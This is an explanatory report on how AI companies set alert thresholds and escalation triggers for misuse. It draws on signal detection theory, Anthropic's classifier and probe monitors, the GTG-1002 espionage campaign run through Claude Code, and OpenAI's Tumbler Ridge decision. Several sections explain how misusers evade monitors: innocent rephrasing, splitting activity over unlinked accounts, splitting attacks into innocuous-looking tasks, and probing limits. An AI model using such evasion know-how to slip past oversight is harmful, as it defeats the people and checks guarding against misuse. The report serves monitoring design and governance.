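# Alert thresholds and escalation triggers for AI incidents, and how monitored parties game them

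## How an alert threshold works and what its errors cost

An alert threshold is the value of a score, count or rate above which a monitoring system raises an alert, a notice that something may be wrong and needs checking. Hospitals set such thresholds for patients' vital signs, banks for cash deposits, and AI companies for conversations that resemble misuse. An escalation trigger is a condition that requires someone to pass a case to a higher level or act on it, for example by pausing a system or notifying an authority. An alert alone doesn't create that obligation. When a chatbot helps someone prepare an attack, or an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision) breaks into another company's network, a response follows only if a signal crosses a threshold and a trigger then requires someone to respond.

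An alert system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert with no real event behind it. A missed event is a real event that raised no alert, or whose alert led to no action. Lowering a threshold to miss fewer events produces more false alarms, and raising it to reduce false alarms means missing more events, so part of setting a threshold is deciding which error to accept. The monitored party, which may be a user, a company, an official or an AI agent, can often work out what the monitor measures and game it by changing that indicator while the behaviour or risk behind it stays the same.

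### The escalation ladder

Suppose a chatbot user asks, over several messages, how to grow and store a dangerous bacterium. A classifier, a program that scores how closely each conversation resembles known misuse, scores this one above the threshold and triggers an alert. A person or another AI model then does a first review, often called triage, to dismiss false alarms. The user may be a microbiology student. If the reviewer doesn't dismiss the case, the company declares an incident, gives it a severity level and puts someone in charge. It then tries to contain the harm, perhaps by suspending the account or switching off a feature. The highest level of escalation is notifying outsiders, such as a regulator, the police or a company under attack.

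*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) counts triage and severity levels as part of detection, because the severity level determines which team receives the alert. It also finds that the AI industry has no standard classification of incidents, which makes it hard to compare triage between companies. The higher severity levels can carry legal deadlines, which run from 2 to 15 days under the European Union's AI Act, depending on the harm. In an analysis of generative-AI cloud services cited in the paper, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

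A real case can be dropped at any handover. If each of the four steps from alert to outside notice passes on 90% of the real cases, only about 66% get through all four. Public documents can give little detail on how these handovers work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's framework 25% for its escalation procedures, based on a sentence that mentions "incident escalation and response pathways".

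### Three kinds of trigger

A volume-based trigger fires when a count or total passes a set level. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who has the figures can check whether they pass the threshold. But a monitored party also knows exactly what level to stay below, and a serious incident can fall below the threshold without any gaming. The paper's example is a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

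An anomaly-based trigger fires when behaviour departs from its usual pattern. In computer security, the idea goes back at least to a 1980 report by James Anderson, quoted in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Anderson suggested that an impostor on someone else's account might show up through use at odd hours or an abnormal volume of data. For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose such a trigger for harm to users' mental health. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for crises such as psychosis or mania. Because this harm is continuous and spread over many people, with no single event that starts or ends it, a trigger based on its presence would fire every week. They would instead escalate when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, much as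 banks do with fraud losses, and they knew of no AI framework that did so. The trigger's main weakness is its baseline, because someone has to decide what is normal, and behaviour that worsens slowly enough can shift the baseline.

A listed-event trigger fires on a single event of a named kind, regardless of the harm so far. It is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. The framework by Gomez and colleagues lists events such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control by the developer. They would accept escalation before any confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. An AI developer often can't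 see both, because it can see its model answer a question about weapons but not what the user does next. The drawback of a list is that it covers only what its drafters thought of, and the monitored party may be able to argue that an event does not fit the listed description.

### Signal detection theory

Every trigger relies on a noisy indicator. Radar engineers faced this problem in the 1940s, since an echo on the screen might be an aircraft or might be nothing. By 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox had worked out the mathematics, and in the same year Wilson Tanner and John Swets were laying the groundwork for its use in psychology. It appealed to psychologists because it distinguishes between how well people can tell a signal from noise and how ready they are to report one, which older experiments had not separated. A sentry reports fainter sounds in wartime than in peacetime, even though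 the sentry's hearing is the same.

In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless conversations form a bell curve, and the scores of dangerous conversations form an equally wide bell curve with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is called the separation, or d′ ("d-prime"). The curves overlap, so any threshold cuts through both. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that score above the threshold and raise an alert. The sensitivity, or hit rate, is the share of dangerous conversations that do.

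When d′ = 2, a threshold 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless mean gives false alarms on 6.7% of harmless conversations and catches 69% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to 3.0 standard deviations cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.13%, but it also lowers the hit rate to 16%. No threshold between the two gives both a 0.13% false-alarm rate and a 69% hit rate.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for all these settings, from the strictest threshold to the loosest. The area under the curve measures how well the monitor discriminates, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A coin toss would give an area of 0.5, a separation of 2 gives about 0.92, and a perfect monitor would give 1. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve. To get a better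 curve, the operator needs better evidence, which increases the separation.

Gaming also reduces the separation between the two curves. A user who learns to phrase a dangerous request innocently lowers its score, which moves the dangerous curve towards the harmless one. If the separation for such users falls from 2 to 1 while the threshold stays at 1.5, the hit rate falls from 69% to 31%. The false-alarm rate stays at 6.7%, so an operator who watches only false alarms will not notice the drop in hit rate.

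### Where to put the threshold

The theory gives the menu and leaves the choice open. To choose, someone has to put a cost on each error. Let p be the probability that a particular case is a real event, C_false the cost of escalating a harmless case, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real one alone, each measured against the cost of the right decision. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the money and trouble go to waste only if the case is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalation is the cheaper course when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

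p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, escalation is justified when the event is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, a probability of 1% is enough. By the same rule, each further step of escalation should require a higher probability, because a mistake does more harm. A needless review wastes a few minutes, a wrongful suspension deprives someone of their account, and a police visit to an innocent person is much worse.

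Choosing an alert threshold requires a value judgment about how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed event. A company can measure what it pays its reviewers, but no experiment can determine how to weigh reading a stranger's private conversation against a small chance of saving a life. Two companies with identical classifiers could therefore set different thresholds without either making an arithmetic mistake. The person who chooses the threshold usually does not bear most of the consequences. False alarms affect reviewers and the users whose conversations they read or whose accounts they close. Missed events harm victims who may never have used the product and had no say in the threshold. The company bears only part of the consequences of either error, through wages, lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

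*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts the cost of an intrusion detector as the cost of running it plus the damage from undetected attacks. For a firm that guards its own network, this covers nearly all of the cost. The same accounting, applied to monitoring a chatbot's users, omits the harm to users who are wrongly suspected.

The rule also treats each case in isolation, but reviewers have limited time. When a false alarm delays a real case in the queue, the harm includes that delay as well as the minutes spent reading the false alarm.

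### Rare events and large numbers

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even an excellent classifier can raise mostly false alerts. The base rate is how common real events are among everything monitored. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That performance is excellent and requires a separation of about 4.4 in the bell-curve picture. The classifier catches 9 of the 10 dangerous conversations, but it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,990. Precision, the share of alerts that are real events, is about 0.09%. Reading the alerts at five minutes each would take about 830 hours a day, the full shifts of more than a hundred people.

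Axelsson made the same argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produced a million log records a day, including two intrusions that left ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, still a good rate in most fields, only about 2% would be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector far more than its sensitivity does. The chatbot would need an even lower rate, about one in a million, for half of its alerts to be real. Two decades after Axelsson, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the problem persisted and that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

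The usual remedy for so many false alerts is a second review, and AI companies do run their filters in several stages. Suppose a second model reviews the roughly 10,000 alerts with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. It passes on about 8.6 of the 9 real alerts and about 100 of the false ones, leaving roughly 109 for a person to read, of which 7.9% are real. Reading all 10,000 was worthwhile only if a miss was at least 1,100 times as bad as a wasted reading. Acting on all 109 is worthwhile if a miss is at least about 12 times as bad as acting wrongly. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second model loses some real cases and can't recover any that the classifier missed.

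### When both reviews make the same mistakes

Most of that gain depends on the word "independent". If the classifier mistakes chemistry homework for weapons work and the reviewing model does too, the homework sails through both. The effect is easy to compute, with a correlation between the errors of the two reviews that runs from 0 (none) upwards:

| Review of the 10 million conversations | Real alerts left | False alarms left | Precision |
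|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Plus reviewing model, independent errors | 8.6 | about 100 | 7.9% |
| Plus reviewing model, error correlation 0.05 | 8.6 | about 1,700 | 0.5% |
| Plus reviewing model, error correlation 0.21 | 8.7 | about 6,700 | 0.13% |

The last of these correlations was measured, though on a different task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten large language models as judges of other systems' output and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. This made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which made it equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.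 A standard formula reproduces both the 3.5 and the 2.2: k judges with an average correlation r between their errors are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones.

These judges graded answers and often made errors. The table doesn't predict how misuse monitors would perform, because their errors on harmless conversations are rare and may overlap more or less than the judges' errors did. But it does show that a small overlap is enough to undermine the second review.

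There are reasons to expect a second reviewer to repeat some of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. This largely describes a company that checks its own classifier with its own best model. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from passing cases between language models and specialised decision models, because the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised models. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to find the mistakes they share before anyone relies on their agreement. A monitor could extend this by changing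 the evidence as well as the reviewer, for example by using the account's history in the second review.

### Alert fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

So far this section has assumed that reviewers never tire. Axelsson doubted that this would hold at his hypothetical site, where a single security officer answered the alarms. He believed that low precision would soon "teach" the officer to ignore all of them, even if there was time to investigate each one. This decline in attention after many false alarms is called alert fatigue, and a monitored party can exploit it. Axelsson noted in a footnote that people in the security trade had long known to defeat a building's alarm during the day, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

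Medicine has the best records of alert fatigue, because hospital software logs both the alert and what the doctor did next. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible mechanisms. Clinicians may be overloaded by the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a patient's visit.

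The best-known case of an alert likely to cause fatigue is the Epic sepsis model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a program that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, a base rate of 7%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, which in the bell-curve picture is a separation of about 0.5. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the program flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its precision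 was 12%, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had not given antibiotics in time to 183 of the patients it caught, and these are the cases where the alert could have helped.

Epic had reported an area of 0.76 to 0.83. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, attributes the gap to how Epic built the model. Its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. In effect, the model was trained to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The validation measured the burden of alerts but not how that burden changed doctors' attention. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier screening process had produced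 so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. When the hospital introduced a new model, its staff chose a threshold meant to prevent this from happening again, and accepted a sensitivity of 76% instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, built with a different method and adjustable to each hospital's own patients, although more than 100 health care organisations still used the original as of August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. It performed better than the old version at every site. With the threshold set at 60% sensitivity, precision was still only 13% to 26%. The score that produced this sensitivity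 ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. Precision also depended on the base rate. The model discriminated best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an area of 0.92, but sepsis was rare there and precision was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University the area was 0.85, but precision reached 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common.

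Those figures also depend on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area without showing its scores to the staff. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, precision was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each real one. When they counted every prediction separately, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward sees, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each real one. They then simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one fires. The area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the muting then silences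 the alerts closer to when they fall ill.

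## Misuse monitors at AI companies: automatic filters, reviewers and account-level counts

AI developers handle far more cases than a hospital does, and dangerous ones are much rarer, so programs have to do nearly all the reading. A filter that needs little computing power scores every exchange (the user's messages and the model's answer) while the model is still writing. A second model, which needs more, rereads the exchanges that the filter flags and can stop the answer. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers also run slower classifiers over flagged exchanges afterward, and periodically search stored logs for problems that the real-time filters can't detect. People review the small remainder. Companies can also count flags by account, and review or suspend a user for a month of borderline requests even if no single request would have justified it.

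### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for the automatic stages. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. The developers train the filters on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content. When a new threat appears, they can edit the description and retrain. One filter checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's output as it appeared. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 38,000 refusals, nearly all of them mistaken if dangerous requests are as rare as in the earlier example.

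In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in steps. They first replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together, because attackers had found ways to make each part look harmless on its own. This version was harder to break but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic, and finally replaced that smaller classifier with a probe. A probe applies a simple formula to numbers the guarded model already computes as it generates text, so it needs no second model. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

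The probe scores every token, and the system uses a running average of these scores so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. When the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second figure includes correct refusals, so false refusals were at most 0.05% of traffic.

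| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

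The table shows that the new design itself reduced refusals by less than a comparison with the 0.38% of 2025 suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the probe or the two-stage arrangement. The saving in compute is much clearer, as the new design uses roughly one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

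The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Anthropic paid testers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours of work. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found such methods against the intermediate two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

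Combining different kinds of monitors may reduce the problem of reviewers repeating each other's mistakes. The probe uses the model's internal activations, while the separate classifier uses the text. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the two together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

### Calibrating a threshold on held-out data

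To calibrate a threshold, a developer runs the monitor on conversations not used to train it and chooses the score that gives an acceptable error rate or workload. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older design then refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two despite the same calibration.

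Even when the held-out conversations resemble the real ones, a threshold can look good on a sample by luck. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit that risk. A probe that needs little compute scores every input, and a second probe predicts how much a more compute-intensive model would improve on that score. An input goes to that model only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold. The developer sets a limit on either the share of inputs escalated or the error rate, and chooses an acceptable chance of breaking it, such as 10%. The method then tests candidate thresholds in sequence on held-out data. It accepts a candidate only if a threshold that broke the limit would have been unlikely to do so well, and it stops at the first candidate that fails.

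Suppose reviewers can handle at most 5% of traffic, and the developer has 1,000 held-out conversations. The statistical test accepts a threshold only if it escalates 40 or fewer of them, because a threshold with a true rate above 5% would have less than a 10% chance of escalating so few. A naive developer would allow up to 50. With only 100 held-out conversations, the test would allow at most one escalation.

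Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 random splits of their data, with a target of at least 80% accuracy and a permitted failure rate of 10%. Their method missed the target in 5.6% of trials and the naive approach in 43.6%. But where each approach returned a threshold, theirs sent an average of 45% of inputs to the expensive model, compared with 21% for the naive one. In about a third of trials their method could not certify any threshold, which a developer might take as a warning that the evidence was too weak.

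Pona and colleagues also tested a model that used more compute than the probe but usually performed worse. Methods that had to use a fixed review budget kept sending inputs to it, and accuracy fell when its output replaced the probe's. Calibrate-Then-Delegate escalated only about 35% of inputs even when allowed to escalate 80%. It is therefore better to treat a review budget as a maximum than as an amount that must be used.

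The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and all future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption can fail after a model update, the arrival of a new group of customers, or a news story that prompts thousands of people to ask about the same poison. Misusers break it deliberately when they learn which phrasings get through and stop sending requests like those the developer used for calibration. The certified error rate then no longer applies to them. They could also push the workload past its limit by flooding the monitor with requests that it escalates.

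The paper's tests also used small datasets in which half the examples were high-stakes. Accuracy is a sensible target for such data, but in live traffic with one dangerous conversation in a million, a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.9999% accurate. A developer would have to certify the miss rate instead, which requires labelled examples of real misuse. To show with 90% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 10% of dangerous conversations, the developer needs at least 22 such examples, and the monitor must catch them all. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 230.

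### Counting flags by account

A company that counts an account's flags over a month can act on evidence that would be too weak in any single exchange. A simple model of these counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ a month. The probability of exactly k flags in a month is then λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. Suppose an ordinary user averages one false flag a month, a misuser averages five flags, and the company reviews any account that reaches a set number in a month.

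| Flags needed for a review | Ordinary users reviewed, per million | Misuser caught, one account | Misuser caught, five unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80,300 | 88% | 34% |
| 4 | 19,000 | 73% | 9% |
| 5 | 3,700 | 56% | 2% |
| 6 | 590 | 38% | 0.3% |

With a five-flag rule, 0.37% of ordinary users come up for review, or about 3,700 in every million. If the misuser uses a single account, the rule catches them 56% of the time. If they spread the same activity evenly over five accounts, each averages one flag, like an ordinary user's account, and there is about a 2% chance that any of them reaches five. Bank customers do much the same when they split a cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit. No threshold fixes this, because the five accounts taken separately look exactly like those of five ordinary people, and the only remaining evidence is whatever connects them.

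An account's count also depends on which stage's flags are included. A user would need 2,000 exchanges a month to average one flag at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's final stage, but only about 18 at the 5.5% rate of its first stage. Counting early-stage flags gives the company more evidence on each account but brings in many more ordinary users.

The Poisson model underestimates how many innocent users will be reviewed, because false flags don't fall evenly. A chemistry teacher or a biosecurity researcher may set off the same filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Suppose one user in 20 averages 4.8 false flags a month and everyone else averages 0.8. The overall average is still one, but the five-flag rule now sends about 27,500 users per million to review, compared with the 3,700 a company would expect from the average alone. About 95% of them come from the small group that is flagged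 often. The company could correct for this by comparing each account with its own history, but then someone who began misusing the system early enough would look normal.

### What linking accounts restores and what it costs

If the company links all five of the misuser's accounts and adds up their flags, the chance of catching the misuser returns to 56%. If it links only three of the five, the chance is about 19%. It might find the links by comparing payment details, devices, network addresses or the content of requests.

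Mistaken links can send many ordinary users to review because they add together the false flags of unrelated people. Five ordinary users on the same university network, wrongly treated as one person, together average five flags a month and reach the threshold 56% of the time. Suppose the company wrongly links 1% of a million ordinary users into groups of five. About 5,600 of those 10,000 people would come up for review, compared with about 3,600 of the other 990,000. The 1% error would raise the total from about 3,700 to 9,200. A link is therefore weak grounds for an automatic suspension, and a person should check it first.

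Account linking reduces privacy for all users, because the company doesn't know in advance which accounts belong together and has to compare them all. A system that can connect a misuser's accounts can also connect an ordinary user's work account to the one they use for questions about an illness. Under the monitoring guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues propose, companies would collect only data strictly necessary for detecting and documenting incidents, and would assess whether someone could re-identify people by linking records, as account linking does deliberately.

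A company could reduce the intrusion by searching for links only from accounts that already have three flags. That would expose about 8% of ordinary users to the search each month instead of all of them, although the company would still have to hold the data for everyone else. It would also limit the monthly chance of catching the misuser with five accounts to 34%, because in the other months none of the five reaches three flags.

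### How Anthropic found the GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and divided it into tasks that looked legitimate one at a time, so a filter that scores single exchanges would have found little to flag.

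According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The signal therefore probably accumulated over many requests, although the company did not disclose what it counted, the threshold or how long the campaign had run before the alert. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Accounts not yet linked to the group could keep operating in the meantime, so the company could contain the attack only as fast as investigators made those links. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

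Anthropic also analysed the tempo and volume of requests and concluded that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It first announced a peak of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. An outsider who set a rate-based alert from the original figure would have put the threshold hundreds of times too high.

Critics questioned how autonomous the campaign had been and how much outsiders could verify. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, acknowledged in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and had checked Claude's results between steps. Jen Easterly, former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew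 which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as tools and network addresses, that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders could not tell without them whether they had been victims too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with companies and research laboratories with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. SC Media acknowledged that confirmation from victims and governments might take time.

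The case shows that a pattern over time can reveal misuse that isn't visible in single requests. It doesn't show how often this works, because campaigns that Anthropic missed aren't in the record. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group wanting secrecy would probably have built its own model, and she suspected that this one wanted to be seen. If so, it was easier to catch than a group that wanted to hide. But IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic told members of Congress the attackers had used a sophisticated network infrastructure to get around the company's safeguards and detection. Network addresses would then have been a poor way to link their accounts.

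The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 numbered threat groups under the misuse report that Anthropic released in September 2026. A longer list could reflect more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish, and readers can't tell which from a count of detected groups.

### What eleven developers publish

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of eleven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Seven explicitly describe user monitoring, and the other four (Anthropic, Magic, Meta and NVIDIA) do not mention it. Six explicitly describe output monitoring, while the rest make a general or ambiguous commitment to it. Only four set out clear channels for escalation and whistle-blowing. About half describe a dedicated incident-response framework, while OpenAI and Cohere refer to response plans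 without giving operational details.

These counts measure what the developers wrote in one kind of document, as Sidhu and colleagues caution. Anthropic has a blank for user monitoring in the survey, yet its account of GTG-1002 describes an investigation of user activity across many requests. A blank may mean that a company doesn't monitor its users or just that its framework omits the subject, and a customer or regulator who has only the framework can't tell which.

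The survey's summaries of the eleven policies contain no numerical alert threshold. xAI, for example, mentions automatic alerts when a threshold is breached but gives no value. The summaries also leave out how many flags trigger a review of an account, over what period the company counts them, how it links accounts and what share of misuse it believes it misses. Anthropic's research papers do give refusal rates, the share of traffic that goes to a second reading and the calibration target on WildChat, but they don't cover what happens to the account behind a refused request. The decision to tell the police is separate and has its own threshold.

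Sidhu and colleagues proposed guidelines in July 2026 to make such monitoring more consistent. Under these guidelines, companies should define and document how many false alarms and missed events they will tolerate, and record how many occur. They should recalibrate thresholds on a schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after a model update, a change to the safety filters or a marked shift in usage. They should log and check each recalibration. To prevent alert fatigue, companies may merge duplicate alerts or prioritize some over others, but the rules that suppress alerts must be open to audit and must never hide a severe alert or a new kind of anomaly.

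Scheduled recalibration addresses the main weakness of Calibrate-Then-Delegate by limiting how far traffic can drift before someone checks the threshold again. A quarterly schedule would still leave someone misusing the model up to three months to exploit a phrasing that gets past the monitor. The guidelines also include no numbers for the tolerances, so a company could comply by documenting a very lax tolerance.

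Recording missed events is the hardest of these duties because reviewers see false alarms but not misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations doesn't help much, because if one conversation in a million is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has at most a 1% chance of containing one. A company has to estimate the miss rate from test attacks, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, or from reports by victims and other companies. Test attacks measure the monitor only against methods the testers thought of.

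### Secrecy and outside checking

The case for secrecy is strongest for account-level rules. A misuser who knows that five flags in a month lead to a review can stop at four, and one who knows how the company links accounts can keep theirs from being linked. Probing for these rules is slow, because the misuser has to lose accounts to learn where the limit is. The threshold on a single exchange is harder to protect, since users learn from every refusal that a request went too far. Anthropic's testers did not need a published cut-off score to find weaknesses.

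Secrecy about the threshold also protects a careless company. Outsiders who don't know the threshold can't object that it flags too many legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers, or that the company raised it to save on reviewers' wages. Wrongly suspended users can't tell whether they broke a rule or accumulated false flags. Because the company weighs harm to users against harm to strangers when it sets the threshold, there is good reason for outsiders to examine it.

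Much of the information needed for that examination would hardly help an attacker. A company could publish its false-refusal rate, its miss rate on test attacks, the date of its last recalibration and the number of suspensions it reversed on appeal without revealing how to stay below the limit. It could show the account-level counts and linking methods to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Outside testing under restricted access already happens. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI tried to break versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But attacks on a filter show only what gets past it. To find out how many innocent users a five-flag rule sends to review, an auditor would need the company's logs and appeal records.

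## OpenAI's rule for referring users to the police

Banning a user from a chatbot doesn't warn anyone else. A company that thinks a user may hurt someone can also tell the police, although neither American nor Canadian law requires it to. OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. It banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town.

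### The Tumbler Ridge case

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer the case because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

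About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports the province's claim, which no court has tested, that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused.

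The attack came on 10 February 2026, nearly eight months after the ban. The 18-year-old user killed two family members at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only afterwards, and it seems to have had no ready way to do so. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) gives the province's timeline. On 11 February, company officials held a meeting, arranged weeks earlier, with a provincial representative to discuss a possible office in Canada. The province says that OpenAI did not tell anyone in government that it might hold evidence about the shooting. On 12 February, the company asked the province for the RCMP's contact details.

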